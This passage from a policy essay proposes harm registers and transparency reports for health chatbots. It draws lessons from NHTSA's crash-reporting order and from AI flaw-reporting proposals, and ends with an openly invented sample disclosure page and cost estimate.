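A developer might do most of these things for good reasons. Short answers are easier to read, and a model should sometimes decline to answer. The remedy is to publish a few figures that are hard to improve together without making the model better. This also reduces the problem Leslie raised about health insurers, that they might change their behaviour to get the best grade even if the criteria weren't ideal. Developers should also explain how they calculate each figure or have an auditor check it, as Texas requires of Pieces Technologies.

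### Crash reports for automated cars

A harm register avoids some of these problems because it counts injuries instead of errors. The United States has required one for automated cars since 2021, under the *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* from NHTSA, its road safety regulator. The order covers cars that drive themselves and cars whose software steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. A company must report a serious crash within five days of learning about it if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Serious crashes include those that kill someone, send someone to hospital or set off an air bag.

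By December 2024, NHTSA had analysed more than 2,700 crashes, and data from the reports had influenced ten investigations and nine recalls, according to KSL's article *Trump team wants to scrap car-crash reporting rule that Tesla opposes*. Some of those recalls might have happened anyway, but two former NHTSA employees said the reports were pivotal to the investigations that led to Tesla's 2023 recalls. They also said that without the reports, the agency would struggle to see patterns across crashes.

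Regulators can also use incident records to check repairs. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, updated its software because its cars sometimes passed stopped school buses. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA is now examining whether the update worked, since most of the incidents it is reviewing happened after Waymo said every affected car had it. (These are traffic violations, not reports under the crash order.) If OpenAI announced it had fixed a mistake about children's doses, regulators could check that claim against later incidents.

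A register needs someone with the power to punish gaps in it, because companies don't always report properly. Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned mostly by General Motors, agreed to pay $1.5 million after NHTSA took action against it for incomplete reports about a crash involving a pedestrian (Chapman, 2024, *NHTSA*, Associated Press). It had already recalled all 950 of its cars and lost its Californian licence to carry passengers without a driver. NHTSA has also investigated Tesla for filing reports months late, which Tesla blamed on problems with its data collection (*Investigation*, on the trade site CarComplaints).

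A more basic problem is that a company has to report only the crashes it knows about. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation, describes two fatal crashes involving Ford's driver-assistance system. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but hadn't designed the data collection to transmit crash details. It learned of one death two weeks later from a social media post, and of the other a month later from federal investigators.

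Consumer Reports wants any company with the technology to monitor its cars to be required to look for crashes. NHTSA received several comments about when the duty to report should begin, but decided in May 2026 to leave the order unchanged.

This rule can make careful companies look dangerous. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes because it finds out about more of them. The agency also doesn't collect the number of cars each company has on the road or how far they drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from its data alone. Companies can ask it to keep their crash descriptions confidential, which makes the causes harder for outsiders to study.

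A register for chatbots would have all these problems, and the first would be worse. A car may record a collision, but ChatGPT cannot detect an injury that follows from its answer. If OpenAI began asking users what had happened to them, its harm count would rise, and a rival that asked nobody could appear safer. The register should therefore include the number of answers each company's chatbot gave and how hard the company looked for injuries.

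### Proposals for AI

Narayanan and Kapoor want AI companies to publish transparency reports like those of social media companies. A company would define each kind of harmful output, explain how it detects such output, state how often users encountered it, and assess how well the company's safeguards worked. The proposal covers factual errors, because one of its categories is wrong medical, legal or financial information that people rely on too much.

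They argue that this is practical because a company can estimate a frequency from a small sample. Software can pick out the medical conversations, and experts can then decide which answers were wrong. They expect companies to object to the cost of experts, to the legal and reputational risk, and to giving competitors information about how people use their products. They answer the objection about legal and reputational risk by saying that the reports are meant to reveal poor performance. That is a good answer for the public, but it gives companies no reason to volunteer. They conclude that governments should require the reports if companies won't publish them.

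Developers' reports would count harmful outputs rather than injuries, which is their main gap. They would still give the number of answers and the share with a major error, two of the quantities needed to estimate serious losses.

Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) describes a plan by Shayne Longpre and colleagues for handling mistakes that outsiders find. People would report flaws on a standard form, companies would promise not to sue or ban those who test their models in good faith, and a new coordination centre would pass reports to every developer affected. The centre would be useful because models built in similar ways often share flaws. If a pharmacist found that ChatGPT confused two strengths of a children's medicine, Claude and Gemini might be making the same mistake.

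The team has since built such a form. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing ways to report AI flaws and consulted 49 experts, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously. Most collected the model's name but not details developers need to find the fault, such as the model's version or whether the person used an app or a website. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting systems.

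A wrong dose in an AI's answer doesn't fit easily into the existing reporting systems, because three of the four run by developers are for security weaknesses. The fourth, OpenAI's form for reporting content, covers safety incidents. The new form accepts any flaw, even one that hasn't hurt anyone, and Longpre and colleagues define a flaw broadly enough to include a dangerous factual error. The form can also send a single report to several developers and databases.

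A flaw report like the pharmacist's would help developers correct a particular mistake, but thousands of such reports wouldn't show what share of answers were wrong, since people report only what they notice. A transparency report can estimate that share from a random sample, but the sample will probably miss a mistake that occurs once in a million answers, so a good disclosure would draw on both kinds of report.

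### A one-page disclosure for a health chatbot

Such a disclosure could fit on one page. Every figure in this example is an invention:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product | Consumer app, version 4.2, default setting, web search on |
| Period | July to September 2026 |
| Volume | 40 million answers to health questions; 1.2 million questions declined |
| Answers with a major error | 2.1% (95% confidence interval: 1.6% to 2.5%) |
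| How measured | Two clinicians read each of 4,000 randomly chosen answers, 1,000 of each type; a third settled disagreements |
| Accuracy of automated grader | Found 128 of the 160 answers with major errors (80%); wrongly flagged 115 of the other 3,840 (3%) |
| Reported serious harms | 31 reports: 9 probably linked to a wrong answer, 14 unclear, 8 not linked |
| Corrections | Two recurring errors fixed; 12,000 users told that they had received one |

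A major error here means a false statement that could lead someone to do something harmful or to go without care they need. The page would also break the results down by type of question:

| Type of question | Answers | Questions declined | Major error (95% interval) | Vital warning missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General information | 24 million | 1% | 1.0% (0.5% to 1.8%) | 1.2% |
| Symptoms | 10 million | 5% | 3.0% (2.1% to 4.3%) | 7.0% |
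| Adults' medicines | 5 million | 4% | 4.0% (3.0% to 5.4%) | 6.0% |
| Children's medicines | 1 million | 20% | 8.0% (6.5% to 9.8%) | 9.0% |

The overall rate weights each type of question by its share of the 40 million answers. Averaging the four rates would give 4%, almost twice the overall rate, because the clinicians deliberately read as many answers about children's medicines as about general health. The last column is there because error rates don't count omissions, which made up most of the severe errors in the NOHARM study.

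The most helpful figure for a user is the error rate for their type of question. Few people would look up the page, so the app should show the figure when it matters. Beside a dose for a child, it could state that about one in 12 of its answers about children's medicines contains a major error, and ask the parent to check the label. This would be far more specific than the present notice, although it wouldn't change what a parent does if they always check the label. Showing the 1% figure for general information is riskier, because people who see it might stop checking.

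A business customer could use the breakdown to estimate its own error rate. Suppose an online pharmacy expects half its customers' questions to be about adults' medicines and half about children's. Its expected error rate is (4% + 8%) ÷ 2 = 6%, nearly three times the overall figure. The pharmacy would also need the first row, because the results might not apply if it turned off web search or used another version. It could compare rival products only if their developers used the same definitions and methods, which they probably won't do unless a regulator or large customers insist.

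A regulator could multiply the volumes by the error rates to estimate how many seriously wrong answers the chatbot gave. In this example, it gave about 80,000 about children's medicines and about 300,000 about symptoms in three months. The error rate is highest for children's medicines, but there are far more wrong answers about symptoms, so a regulator would want to know which group causes more injuries. The nine reported harms probably linked to wrong answers are a minimum, so they aren't enough to tell. A regulator could use them to decide where to start, and could call a sample of users who agreed to follow-up to estimate how many injuries the reports missed.

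The automated grader's accuracy matters most for corrections. If it performed equally well on every subject and searched all million answers about children's medicines, it would find about 64,000 of the 80,000 wrong ones and wrongly flag about 27,600 others. A company that notified everyone whose answer was flagged would send about three in ten of its warnings to people whose answers were right. That might be acceptable if the message asked parents to recheck a dose, but if it told them to stop a medicine, pharmacists should review the flagged answers first.

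One quarter's figures wouldn't be enough to detect small improvements. Clinicians would need to read about 2,550 answers from each period, rather than a quarterly sample of 1,000, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate on children's medicines from 8% to 6%. Four quarterly samples would be enough to compare one year with the next, unless the model had changed so much that a yearly average meant little.

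### What the page would cost

The crash reports give a rough idea of what keeping a register would cost. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* estimates that about 110 companies will file 9,574 reports a year, each taking about two hours. That comes to 19,208 hours of staff time, which would cost about $2.4 million, or roughly $250 per report. Reports about chatbots would take longer, because someone would have to compare medical records with a conversation.

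Most of the cost of the sample page would come from clinicians reading answers. These estimates assume that they earn $150 an hour and take ten minutes over each answer, and that they disagree about 9% of answers:

| Task | Hours per quarter | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two clinicians read 4,000 answers | 1,333 | $200,000 |
| A third clinician settles 360 disagreements | 60 | $9,000 |
| Clinicians investigate 31 harm reports, ten hours each | 310 | $46,500 |
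| Statisticians and engineers, at $126 an hour | 400 | $50,400 |
| Total | 2,103 | About $306,000 |

That comes to about $1.2 million a year, or less than one cent per answer. Even if the true cost were five times that, a large developer could easily afford it. An independent audit, legal advice and follow-up calls to users would add to the total, and the calls could cost the most if many people needed medical follow-up.

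A small developer would find it harder, because the number of answers clinicians must read depends on the precision required and hardly on how many answers the chatbot gives. A company with 400,000 answers a quarter would pay about 76 cents per answer if its other costs were the same. It could have clinicians read 250 answers of each type every quarter and publish once a year, which would cut the cost of reading by 75% and give the same precision for the full year. It should still report serious injuries as soon as it learns of them.
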